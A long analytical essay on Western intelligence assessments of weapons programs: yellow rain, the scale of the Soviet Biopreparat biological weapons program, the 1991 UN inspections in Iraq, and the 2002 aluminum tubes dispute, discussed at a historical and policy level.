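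Checking the yellow rain charge required much less. *Epidemic Field Investigation* proposes that investigators of such allegations follow the well-tested steps that epidemiologists use for outbreaks. Interviewers would then have questioned people from the same villages who had not reported an attack. Laos and Vietnam refused to let United Nations experts visit the alleged sites, so the experts could not collect fresh samples there, but several other checks required nobody's consent. The U.S. government could have sent unlabeled controls to Minnesota and asked a second laboratory to repeat the positive results before Haig spoke. It could also have examined the spots under a microscope, since American investigators had samples in 1979, more than two years before the scientist at Porton Down did so. In 1977 a Chinese journal had described yellow showers in Jiangsu Province. Villagers had feared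 the showers were poison from aircraft, but scientists from Nanjing University identified them as bee droppings. Western investigators did not learn of that article until 1983.

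## Biopreparat: how a program of tens of thousands of people was underrated

The Sverdlovsk laboratory that leaked anthrax in 1979 was one site in a weapons program of about 65,000 people. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that developed and produced germ weapons behind a front of vaccine and drug research. American agencies had suspected since the early 1950s that the Soviet Union had biological weapons, and by the mid-1980s they had largely worked out how it hid the newest part of the program. But nothing they have declassified suggests that they grasped the program's size before two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

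### A weapons program inside a civilian industry

The Soviet Union began work on germ weapons in 1928, but by the late 1960s the program was doing poorly. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, most senior defense officials had come to think that nuclear weapons made it unimportant. One of the program's scientists recalled that the military command considered closing it. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades in favor of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko.

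Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good connections in the Communist Party, helped change the leaders' minds. He argued that genetic engineering could produce microbes better suited to war than any found in nature. Such work could also bring money to a neglected science. The party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. About four months later, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site inspection from the British draft of the treaty.

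The Ministry of Defense kept its own institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and tested weapons in the open air on an island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat, which the leadership created in 1973, had institutes for bacteria at Obolensk and for viruses at Koltsovo, and a large production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. It officially belonged to the civilian medical and microbiological industry, but a directorate of the Ministry of Defense funded it, supervised its work and supplied most of its staff (Smithson, 2025, *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*). The Ministry of Agriculture developed weapons against crops and livestock, and the Ministry of Health had its institutes look for microbes that might make useful weapons.

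Leitenberg's lecture slides for CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, describe what Biopreparat told different people about its work. It told local people that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 percent of the work was civilian, as cover. It told staff with more access that they were developing defenses against germ weapons. Only people with a special clearance officially learned that the purpose was offensive. At the virus institute, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance. Many of the others must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, remarked that only a baby could have failed to understand what the work was for.

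Production was easier to hide than research. Many Biopreparat plants made veterinary products and medicines for sale at home and abroad. According to Leitenberg, at least seven or eight factories were ready to switch to making weapons if a major war seemed near, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of the order. An inspector who visited one in peacetime might have found an ordinary factory and no weapons.

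### What American agencies estimated before 1989

In *The Probability of Soviet Employment of BW and CW*, an estimate for 1951 to 1954, American agencies thought it "highly probable" that the Soviets had an extensive program to develop biological weapons. They were still assessing the subject in 1969, when the CIA's *Secretariat Summary of USIB Agenda for 13 February* listed a "regularly scheduled" estimate of Soviet chemical and biological warfare, which replaced a separate biological estimate from 1964.

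In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was skeptical about biological weapons, because their effects were delayed and unpredictable and the Soviet population was vulnerable to them. It thought the Soviets had some ability to retaliate in kind but would be very reluctant to use such weapons first. Smithson calls this "far off the mark" and cites Soviet war plans that assigned plague and smallpox to attacks on cities. Her criticism is too harsh for 1969, since Zilinskas found much the same skepticism among Soviet commanders in those years. The estimate became outdated about two years later, when the Soviet leadership approved the expansion, but the agencies had too little information to notice.

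In their 2012 history of the program, Leitenberg and Zilinskas rated American intelligence on it as "meager and often of dubious value" for 1970 to 1979 and as somewhat better for the 1980s. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the passage.

Two declassified documents show the improvement. The first is a Special National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA's *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications* (1984; "BCW" means biological and chemical warfare). The agencies believed the Soviets had a program to research and develop novel agents using genetic engineering. They acknowledged that the same research had peaceful uses, and thought it difficult or impossible to tell weapons work from drug development on scientific evidence alone. They also thought that even on-site inspections would not guarantee catching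 a violation in time.

The second document is the CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), an interagency memorandum. The agencies described secret research institutes across the country that would hold small quantities of new organisms. When the government needed weapons, the institutes would send these "seed" cultures to specially equipped civilian plants, which could probably convert to weapons production in days or weeks. This is close to the system the defectors later described. The agencies also identified Ovchinnikov as head of the council that coordinated Soviet biotechnology research, though the released text does not connect him with weapons.

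They thought limited testing of prototypes might have begun by 1981 but did not believe that the new agents were available in large quantities. According to Leitenberg, they were right, because the stockpiles in 1990 still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified. Smithson disagrees in part and writes that the Soviets had made weapons from antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax.

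It is harder to tell whether the agencies had good reasons for these judgments. The 1984 estimate lists reasons for believing the program existed, but the CIA has blacked them out. In both documents the agencies treated yellow rain as a proven case of toxin use, so a reader who already doubted that charge would have had some excuse for doubting the rest.

The public received a cruder picture. The Defense Intelligence Agency's booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) listed seven agents that officials believed the Soviets had developed: anthrax, tularemia, plague, cholera, botulinum toxin, enterotoxin and mycotoxins. Only anthrax, tularemia, plague and botulinum toxin are among the nine agents that Zilinskas says the Soviet military had turned into weapons in the program's first decades. The list left out smallpox, perhaps the most powerful of the nine. It included mycotoxins, the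 supposed poison in yellow rain, though Leitenberg says the program never produced them. Officials may have known more than they published, but the list overstated the program in some respects and understated it in others.

The booklet also states that the United States had seen "no reduction" in Soviet offensive activity since the Convention took effect in 1975. This was true, but activity had grown enormously. The CIA's *Soviet Chemical Warfare Agent Production Program* repeats an August 1986 judgment that the Soviets had the world's "most comprehensive" chemical and biological warfare program. Calling the biological program the most comprehensive was a weak claim, because the United States and Britain had given up theirs. A reader could not have learned from either statement whether the Soviet program employed two thousand people or sixty thousand.

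### What the defectors reported and what others could check

Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Over several months of questioning, he described a very large organization that was engineering new disease agents. Britain shared his account with the United States, and on May 14, 1990, the two countries' ambassadors in Moscow delivered a formal protest (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*), but Soviet leaders denied everything.

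Soviet documents later confirmed the core of what he had said. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, kept papers that show ministers discussing how to keep the program hidden. The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memo about the program. Zaikov wrote that by 1985 the Ministry of Defense had 12 "recipes", meaning prepared agents, and the means to use them. The memo was misleading in places, but Zaikov had no obvious reason to invent an illegal arsenal in a private memo to Gorbachev.

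British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than they had arrived. In September 1992 the new Russian government signed a statement admitting that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. At Stepnogorsk, visitors saw a building with ten four-story fermenters, each with a capacity of 20,000 liters. The admission and the site visits are evidence of a large illegal program that doesn't depend on any defector's honesty.

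Alibek had been Biopreparat's deputy director and had run one of its largest plants, so he could describe the whole organization, which Pasechnik could not. But Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to follow top-level decisions about weapons and war plans. They learned about the military side largely from conversations with military scientists. Alibek was therefore probably much more reliable about laboratories and factories than about missiles and targets.

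Alibek's best-known claim about missiles is that the Soviet leadership decided in 1988 to put plague and smallpox on the SS-18, an intercontinental missile with multiple warheads. Christopher Davis, a former British defence intelligence analyst, went further in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999), writing that missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985. Leitenberg objects in his CISSM slides that the SS-18 claim does not appear in the records of Alibek's debriefings and that American intelligence does not believe the system existed. He thinks development began in the 1970s and stalled.

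Without the missile, the likely targets were in Europe and China, because the delivery systems that other evidence supports were spray tanks and cluster bombs for medium-range bombers, which could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. Smithson repeated the missile claim in 2025, but Leitenberg has the better case. If Alibek had known of plague missiles aimed at American cities, it is hard to see why his debriefings would not mention them.

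Claims about exotic microbes also vary in how well they are supported. Alibek recalled a 1989 meeting at which another scientist, Serguei Popov, presented an engineered organism that gave laboratory animals one illness and then paralyzed them. Popov has also spoken publicly about the program, so investigators could question both men. There is less support for a reported cross between smallpox and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a brain infection. The director of the virus institute admitted only that his staff had made such combinations with vaccinia, the much milder virus used in smallpox vaccine.

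### Counting people and tons

Writers agree more on how many people worked in the Soviet program than on where they worked. Davis gives Biopreparat 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees at its height, and adds about 15,000 people in military facilities. Smithson counts just under 40 Biopreparat sites and about 30,000 employees on weapons work, with 15,000 people under the military directorate and about 10,000 in agriculture. Her total is also about 65,000. Theriot's review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says Leitenberg and Zilinskas give the same total in that book.

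These figures may share a source, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Smithson cites Alibek's memoir for hers. The total also depends on whom one counts. Davis notes that some of the 52 sites were workshops, garages or cover operations, and that most employees were not officially told the program's purpose. A program with 65,000 people on its payroll might have had only a few thousand who knew they were making weapons. An intelligence agency trying to recruit an informant would have cared more about the smaller number.

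Estimates of output differ more widely. Alibek claimed in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that he had exaggerated how much the country produced or could produce. Smithson answers that visits to Stepnogorsk and other plants revealed "astonishing production capacities", and she says one Stepnogorsk building could make 300 tons of anthrax in ten months. Davis says at least nine sites each had a capacity of hundreds of tons.

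The fermenters support Alibek's claims about how much the plants could have made, but they aren't evidence of actual production, because a reserve plant is meant to stand ready. Tonnages are also hard to compare. Davis writes that before 1969 American plants such as the one at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could produce 650 tons of agent a month, more than twenty times the monthly rate claimed for the Stepnogorsk building. One figure may be for liquid culture and the other for dried powder. Until we know what each ton contains, we can conclude only that Soviet capacity was very large.

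### Why the agencies underrated it

Davis blames the underestimate on inattention. He writes that after President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, governments transferred or retired the people who understood biological weapons, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. Nixon's decision had also left the impression that these weapons were uncontrollable and of little military use. Davis calls the result "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. In 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, a senior British policy official described any threat from biological weapons as "nebulous".

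The loss of expertise may have been especially harmful because Soviet research followed earlier American work. Leitenberg found that virtually every research direction in the Soviet program after 1972 continued work already discernible in the American program before 1969. Scientists who had worked on the American weapons would have been well placed to recognize the pattern, but many had moved on to other work.

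Analysts also naturally assumed that Soviet leaders reasoned as Western ones did. The United States had decided that germ weapons were not worth keeping, and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so a huge secret expansion seemed to make little sense. According to Davis, Soviet officials made the opposite mistake, because they could not believe that the United States would be so foolish as to give up its weapons, and they regarded the Convention as a worthless piece of paper.

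But even fully attentive agencies would have had trouble. From above, a germ-weapons plant looks like any other factory with fermenters, so satellites were of limited use. Human sources were scarce, since scientists who objected to the work did not dare to quit and only the most trusted could travel abroad. No high-level member of the program defected until 1989. Even a recruited scientist would usually have known about only part of one institute.

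Koblentz, a scholar of biological weapons, puts more weight on these difficulties in *Living Weapons* (2009). He thinks American intelligence on the Soviet program had serious problems but was "better than commonly understood". Davis, by contrast, writes that it took technical experts until 1989–1991 to persuade the world and their own governments that the program was real.

The declassified estimates contradict Davis on that point, at least for the American agencies. In January 1984, almost six years before Pasechnik defected, the heads of the agencies approved an estimate stating that the program existed. Davis may still be right about ministers and presidents, who do not always accept what their agencies tell them. He may also be right about Britain, where he worked, since the American papers cannot be used to check British estimates. His account fits the 1970s well, when the Soviets built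 Biopreparat and American intelligence was at its poorest.

The same documents give Koblentz less support on the program's size and sophistication. The agencies understood that civilian plants could convert to weapons production, but no released passage gives a number of employees or a tonnage, though the redacted passages may. They also thought Soviet biotechnology was two to four years behind the West overall, although they allowed for excellent work in favored areas. Western scientists who later visited the laboratories marveled at what the Soviets had achieved, often with poor equipment.

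By the 1980s, then, the agencies' main error was underestimating the program's size. Their sources let them describe how the system worked but not count its parts. This explains the error better than inattention does, because the agencies were by then writing long studies of the subject. More analysts at headquarters would not have filled the gap, but Pasechnik did, because he had run one of the institutes.

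### The American disinformation effort

From about 1965, while American analysts were trying to judge the Soviet program, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon ended the American program in November 1969, they sent messages that the United States was secretly continuing it. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971 and had it stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee approved an expansion of the Soviet program.

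The timing suggests that the operation may have influenced the Soviet decision. In 2012 Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American program had never ended. Newspapers reported this suggestion, including the Bangor Daily News in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress he believed the operation had not affected the Soviet decision. None of the former officials and scientists he interviewed supported a link, and he found no mention of the false messages in the Central Committee papers he had seen.

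Leitenberg's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. The papers he relies on date from 1986 to 1992, at least 14 years after the decision. The records from 1971 are still closed, and he knows of the scientists' proposal that year only from later accounts. Officials protecting a secret source would also have had good reason not to name it in a policy paper. On the other hand, the Soviet leadership had other grounds for its suspicion. In August 1967, while the American program still existed, it issued a secret decree that reviewed the evidence for that program and called for Soviet preparations to match it. The false messages probably made an existing belief easier to keep. It is unknown whether the leadership would have approved the expansion without them.

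The belief that the United States had a secret biological weapons program, or at least the claim, lasted as long as the Soviet program did. KGB officers told Biopreparat's scientists that the United States was doing the same work but never showed them evidence, and Zaikov repeated the claim to Gorbachev in 1990. By then Soviet intelligence had failed for nearly twenty years to find any site in the United States where the work was taking place. It could have taken this failure as a sign that there was no such program, but a well-hidden program would also have left nothing to find, as the Soviet Union's own had shown.

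## Iraq in 1991: what inspectors found that analysts had missed

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. According to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), they based this judgment on not having detected a formal, coordinated nuclear weapons program. After the Gulf War of early 1991, they learned that Iraq did have such a program and that it went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization".

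The more likely a search was to find a weapons program if one existed, the more strongly finding nothing suggests that there is none. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent estimate that a program exists and thinks the search would find a real one with probability *d*. If the search never produces false leads, the probability of a program after finding nothing is (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). That is about 5 percent if *d* is 0.95, but about 41 percent if *d* is 0.3.

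In Iraq the chance of detection was low. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, inspected the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad twice a year, but only the facilities that Iraq had declared. These occupied not much more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), written by one of the agency's chief inspectors. In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), Baute, the head of the agency's Iraq office, acknowledged that Iraq carried out most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at the same center.

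### How inspectors uncovered the nuclear program

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons material and facilities and gave the IAEA the right to inspect them. It also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq first denied having any material usable in a nuclear weapon, then submitted a selective list. The list omitted all of Iraq's plants for enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs (Federation of American Scientists, *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*).

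The first inspectors arrived in mid-May. Governments had told them to look for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. At Tuwaitha they found empty, bombed buildings. The Iraqis seemed to have wrecked some of them further to hide what had been there. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, they noticed a huge electrical supply and many identical distribution cabinets. Iraq said the site made transformers, but a transformer factory would not have needed so much power.

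Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha and taking them away. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, examined the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. The discs turned out to be magnets for electromagnetic isotope separation. In this method, a magnetic field bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve into its own collector. The United States had used the method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned it.

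In late June, a second team tried to find the magnets. Guards kept it out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The inspectors arrived at the next camp without warning. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, some of it uncovered.

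On July 7, Iraq admitted to enriching uranium by electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical methods. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium, and inspectors found a second electromagnetic plant under construction at Ash Sharqat. But Iraq still denied designing a weapon. In September inspectors seized documents from two buildings in central Baghdad, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a parking lot for days to get the papers back. One document the inspectors kept was a progress report on an implosion device, which uses explosives to squeeze its nuclear material inward and set it off. In October Iraq admitted to weapons research.

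Albright (1997), who took part in the inspections, reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Iraq pursued at least five enrichment methods, at a total cost of more than $1 billion. Besides the three it declared in July, Iraq had tried gaseous diffusion and, half-heartedly, lasers. His account also suggests why outsiders missed the main method, electromagnetic separation. Iraqi planners chose it in 1981 partly because American scientists had published much of the technology and because the main equipment was not on export control lists. Iraq could therefore buy what it needed without alerting anyone. Analysts looking for purchases of centrifuge parts would have seen only the smaller share of the effort.

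### How close Iraq was to a bomb

By August 1990, Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule. Albright estimates that it could have produced its first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium in 1992 at the earliest if Iraq had found partly enriched uranium to feed it, and in 1993 or later if not. This estimate assumes that the plant's separators worked well, which they did not. Iraq's centrifuge program was still a few years from a working plant.

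Iraq had a faster option, which was to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium it owned as fuel for its research reactors. The IAEA had this fuel under safeguards, meaning that inspectors regularly checked that it was still there. In mid-August 1990 Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to take the fuel secretly and build the bomb within six months. When coalition bombing stopped the work in January 1991, the scientists were several months behind schedule. IAEA inspectors concluded that Iraq could have finished an explosive device by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved certain technical problems. A warhead small enough for its missiles would have taken significantly longer.

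The error in the November 1990 estimate therefore depends on where Iraq would have got the material for a bomb. For uranium that Iraq enriched itself, "the late 1990s" was probably several years too late, though the program's many delays make the true date hard to guess. For a single crude device made from reactor fuel, the estimate may have been too late by most of a decade. The agencies' failure to detect a coordinated program was no reason to worry less about the fuel, because everyone knew that Iraq had it. They most clearly missed the size and variety of the enrichment effort, just as they had missed the size of the Soviet biological program.

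### The biological program and Al Hakam

American and Israeli agencies had warned of an Iraqi biological weapons program in the late 1980s. Just before the war, the CIA reported that Iraq had deployed bombs and rockets filled with anthrax and botulinum toxin, a poison that causes paralysis. The report was broadly right, but experts who had seen the intelligence told Smithson that it was "based more on probabilities than evidence" and contained very little about specific sites.

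The coalition's bombing targets are a rough test of what the agencies knew, as Smithson points out. Aircraft hit two biological weapons sites that analysts had correctly identified, Salman Pak and Al Taji. They also hit Al Muthanna, but as a chemical weapons plant, because analysts did not know of its biological work. Analysts wrongly identified two other sites as producers of biological agents, and bombers destroyed a baby-milk factory that had no part in the program. Bombers also struck 19 storage bunkers, but Iraq had put its filled biological weapons elsewhere.

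Coalition aircraft did not bomb Al Hakam, a plant Iraq had built in the desert south of Baghdad in 1988 to make biological agents. Its fermenters came from a veterinary laboratory and a protein plant. Iraq later said Al Hakam produced about 6,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 liters of anthrax in 1990. Analysts chose targets partly by looking for guard towers, multiple fences and air defenses. Smithson writes that Al Hakam had significant security, while other accounts mention little more than an ordinary fence and guard posts. She also notes that its widely spaced buildings resembled those at Al Muthanna, which analysts might have noticed if they had been looking for a site with the same layout.

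After the war, Saddam Hussein approved a cover story for the Al Hakam plant, which began making a biological pesticide and preparing to make protein for animal feed. Because the products were genuine, inspectors could walk around the plant and still misjudge it. In 1994, according to the chronology CBW Events, an UNSCOM team's internal report concluded that Iraq could not use Al Hakam to make biological weapons, which infuriated some of the team's members.

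For four years Iraq maintained that its biological work had been small and defensive. In March 1995 it still declared that a staff of ten had done research between 1985 and 1990. UNSCOM did not try to verify this declaration because it was so contrary to UNSCOM's own information.

### The missing growth media

UNSCOM broke the stalemate largely by trying to account for Iraq's materials. In autumn 1994 it tried to draw up a material balance, a comparison of everything Iraq had acquired with everything it could show it had used, destroyed or kept. The most important items were fermenters and growth media, the nutrients on which bacteria grow. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the 2003 war, records that the review strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant.

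Iraq imported about 39 tons of growth media in the late 1980s, ostensibly for the Ministry of Health. Hospitals use small amounts of such media to identify infections and usually buy them in packets of 100 to 500 grams, but Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. By mid-1995 the whereabouts of 17 tonnes were in dispute (Down To Earth, *Unveiling the horrors*, 1995).

The missing growth media were much stronger evidence than a photograph of a fermenter. Growth media and fermenters are both dual-use, but a country that had bought tons of media for its hospitals could have said which hospitals had them. Iraq had to explain where the media had gone, and it had no innocent explanation that UNSCOM could confirm. The shortfall did not prove that Iraq had made anthrax, or show whether it had put any agent into weapons.

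On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted it had produced biological agents for offensive use but denied filling any weapons with them. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production figures to account for the missing growth media, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1995). Then, on August 7, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, left Baghdad for Jordan. Ten days later, Iraqi officials withdrew their latest declaration and said they had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. They blamed Kamel for hiding this. On August 20, they directed UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, to a farm they said had belonged to Kamel, where a locked chicken house contained boxes with more than half a million pages, mostly on the nuclear program.

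Kamel's defection was decisive, but inspectors gained most of the benefit before he told them anything. Iraq had admitted making the agents five weeks before he left, so his defection did not prompt that admission. After he left, but before Ekeus interviewed him in Amman on August 22, Iraq admitted filling weapons and produced the documents. Iraqi officials were evidently trying to disclose what they expected him to say before he said it.

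### What inspectors could do that remote analysts could not

Inspectors made progress by combining complementary methods. They used satellite and aircraft images to decide where to go, but Baute found imagery far from sufficient for judging whether nuclear activity was going on. On the ground, they could notice oddities such as the cabinets at Tarmiya, and wipe surfaces to test the particles for traces of enriched uranium. Their visits also gave Iraq a reason to move its equipment, which exposed it to cameras, as happened when the Iraqis dug up magnets that had been invisible while buried.

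Inspectors could then use documents and interviews to test explanations against each other. Before August 1995, Iraq usually offered them one spokesperson for each technical subject. Afterward, they could question all the relevant staff. They had also learned how Iraqi offices kept records, so they knew which reports were missing and could ask for them. According to Smithson, American photo interpreters at first objected when inspectors' findings contradicted their own. Ekeus arranged sessions where biologists who had been inside the buildings went through the images with the interpreters, and the interpretations improved.

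By the end of 1998, the IAEA had concluded that Iraq had not succeeded in making a nuclear weapon. It had removed all known weapon-usable nuclear material and destroyed or disabled Iraq's means of producing more in any useful amount. It warned that finding "no indication" of banned activity did not mean that none existed. Iraq might have kept documents, sample components or a duplicate facility.

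UNSCOM could say much less about biological weapons. According to a United Nations report on the state of Iraq's disarmament (1999), inspectors could not present a material balance for them because they had no firm figures for how much agent Iraq had made or destroyed.

Iraq had created much of this uncertainty itself. In the summer of 1991, it secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons instead of handing them to inspectors. Smithson describes how the staff of the biological program treated the agents with chemicals and blew up the munitions. But Iraq did not provide the records UNSCOM needed to confirm the quantities, and it also claimed to have destroyed things that it had not. In 1992 it declared that it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles when the true number was 83, to hide that it was making its own engines. After that, inspectors had good reason to doubt every claim of destruction,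 including the true ones. Without records, UNSCOM could not tell whether Iraq had blown up an anthrax bomb or buried it in the desert.

### The lesson analysts drew

The discoveries of 1991 and Iraq's continuing efforts to deceive inspectors influenced American assessments of Iraq for the next decade. Analysts had learned that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, that it could hide a billion-dollar program, and that its officials would lie until confronted with proof.

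For several years, analysts applied the lesson with some care. In 1994, an interagency committee on nuclear intelligence judged that Iraq was determined to rebuild its program secretly, probably with centrifuges, but had not yet begun. In 1997, the committee estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a weapon, with some foreign help. It had "no firm evidence" that Iraq had started, but six years after the war it could not be certain whether that period had already begun. As late as December 2000, the agencies wrote that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps toward rebuilding.

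The committee was right in 1997 that it could not rule out a hidden start. But inspectors had spent six years destroying Iraq's enrichment equipment, removing its weapon-usable uranium and visiting its factories without notice, so a large program would have been much harder to hide than in 1990. The lesson of 1991 was that finding nothing means little when few people have been able to look. Analysts who forgot that condition would have undervalued what the inspectors had since achieved.

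Inspectors withdrew in December 1998 because Iraq refused to cooperate, and the chance of detecting new work fell again. The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (July 2002) judged that in their absence Iraq's ability to work without risk of discovery "undoubtedly has increased". That was a reasonable judgment about Iraq's opportunity, but it was not evidence that Iraq had used it. Baute, who had the IAEA's record to defend, complained that without results from the field people took worst-case readings of ambiguous intelligence at face value. He added that the IAEA had publicized its findings poorly and that many officials in national capitals who knew them had moved to other jobs by 2002.

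The WMD Commission faults analysts for letting their suspicion that Iraq still had weapons harden into a presumption, not for the suspicion itself. They came to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons, and some read information that contradicted the presumption as a sign that Iraq was still hiding things. The formula for a fruitless search shows why this was a mistake. The lower the chance of detection, the less finding nothing should reassure an analyst, but even when that chance is zero, the probability of a program stays the same rather than rising. Iraq's blocked gates and false declarations were real grounds for suspicion, but finding nothing did not add to them.

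By 2002, American analysts also feared missing an Iraqi weapons program more than raising a false alarm. They had been badly embarrassed in 1991 by a program they had missed, and had no comparable memory of a false alarm about Iraq. They started with a strong suspicion, which Iraq had earned, and had a rule for discounting any evidence against it, so new evidence could only strengthen it. Evidence for it appeared in 2001, when Iraq tried to buy aluminum tubes that most agencies took to be centrifuge parts.

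## Iraq in 2002: the aluminum tubes

In 2000 Iraq's arms-procurement organization tried to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminum alloy. It worked through a Baghdad trader and a company in Jordan, which found a Chinese manufacturer. American and Australian intelligence learned of the order, and in mid-2001 the Jordanian government seized the first shipment of about 2,000 tubes. According to *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003), the CIA thought it had its first "in your hands" proof of an Iraqi centrifuge program.

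The tubes could be used in either centrifuges or small artillery rockets. A centrifuge's rotor, the thin-walled tube that spins, needs a strong metal. Such a rocket also needs a strong, light tube to hold its burning propellant, and Iraq had been importing tubes for 81-millimeter rockets since the 1980s.

The nuclear judgment in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 rested chiefly on which of these uses Iraq intended for the tubes. Most agencies judged, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program", meaning that it was restoring its ability to enrich uranium, and they called its pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" of this. They wrote that if nobody stopped it, Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009. The question of the tubes was largely technical, and the agencies had the tubes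 and could measure them. As the WMD Commission points out, "the critical facts were known or knowable".

### How the agencies divided

The CIA held from the start that the tubes were for centrifuges, and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency agreed. The CIA's leading analyst on the question had worked in the American centrifuge program until the government canceled it in 1985. Both agencies relied for advice on rockets on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's designated experts on conventional ground weapons. The center could not "totally rule out" rockets but thought the tubes were a poor choice for them. That judgment made the CIA's analysts more confident.

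The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, disagreed. Its analysts thought that Iraq could make the tubes into centrifuge rotors, but that the tubes were poorly suited to that use and were more likely meant for rockets. The State Department accepted Energy's technical analysis. The IAEA reached the same view. Some of its experts had built and run centrifuges with aluminum rotors in Europe in the 1970s.

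The agencies divided differently on whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program at all. Only the State Department dissented, finding at most a limited effort. Energy joined the majority, on the strength of other purchases, Iraq's efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, and a report that Iraq was seeking uranium in Niger. The WMD Commission found this position hard to defend, because without the tubes there was little left:

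- Iraq had tried to buy equipment for making magnets, which centrifuges use, but the sources suggested it was for missiles.
- The estimate stated that many staff at the planned magnet plant had worked on centrifuges. They had in fact worked on electromagnetic separation.
- The Niger report rested on forged documents, and the agencies withdrew it some months after the estimate. No agency except Energy had given it much weight.

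An Energy analyst later conceded that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was *not* rebuilding.

The procedure for writing the estimate was poorly suited to a technical dispute. About ten agencies had one vote each, according to Albright, and those with no knowledge of centrifuges far outnumbered those with some. The standing committee of nuclear specialists that had written the careful assessments of the 1990s never met to discuss the tubes. The committee says it offered to meet in the spring and summer of 2002 but that the CIA replied in August that it was not ready. The CIA says it had asked the committee for an assessment that month. Congress requested the estimate in early September, and the agencies wrote it in weeks instead of the usual months. A committee meeting might not have brought agreement, since the agencies disagreed more about what Iraq wanted the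 tubes for than about what the tubes could do.

### The fit with rockets

The tubes were 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. In 1996 Iraq had told inspectors that it used tubes of the same alloy and exactly these dimensions in its Nasser 81 rocket, a copy of the Italian Medusa rocket. Inspectors had seen thousands of them in Iraqi stores. The Department of Energy described the match in an August 2001 report.

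The CIA treated the opinion of the Army center's rocket analysts as independent support for its own. The analysts later told the WMD Commission that when they gave that opinion, they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81, a rocket Iraq already had, and had not received Energy's report. They had judged the tubes' walls too thick for a rocket, although the Nasser 81's walls were exactly as thick. They had also thought the alloy an unlikely choice, but Russia, Switzerland, the United States and twelve other countries had made rockets from it.

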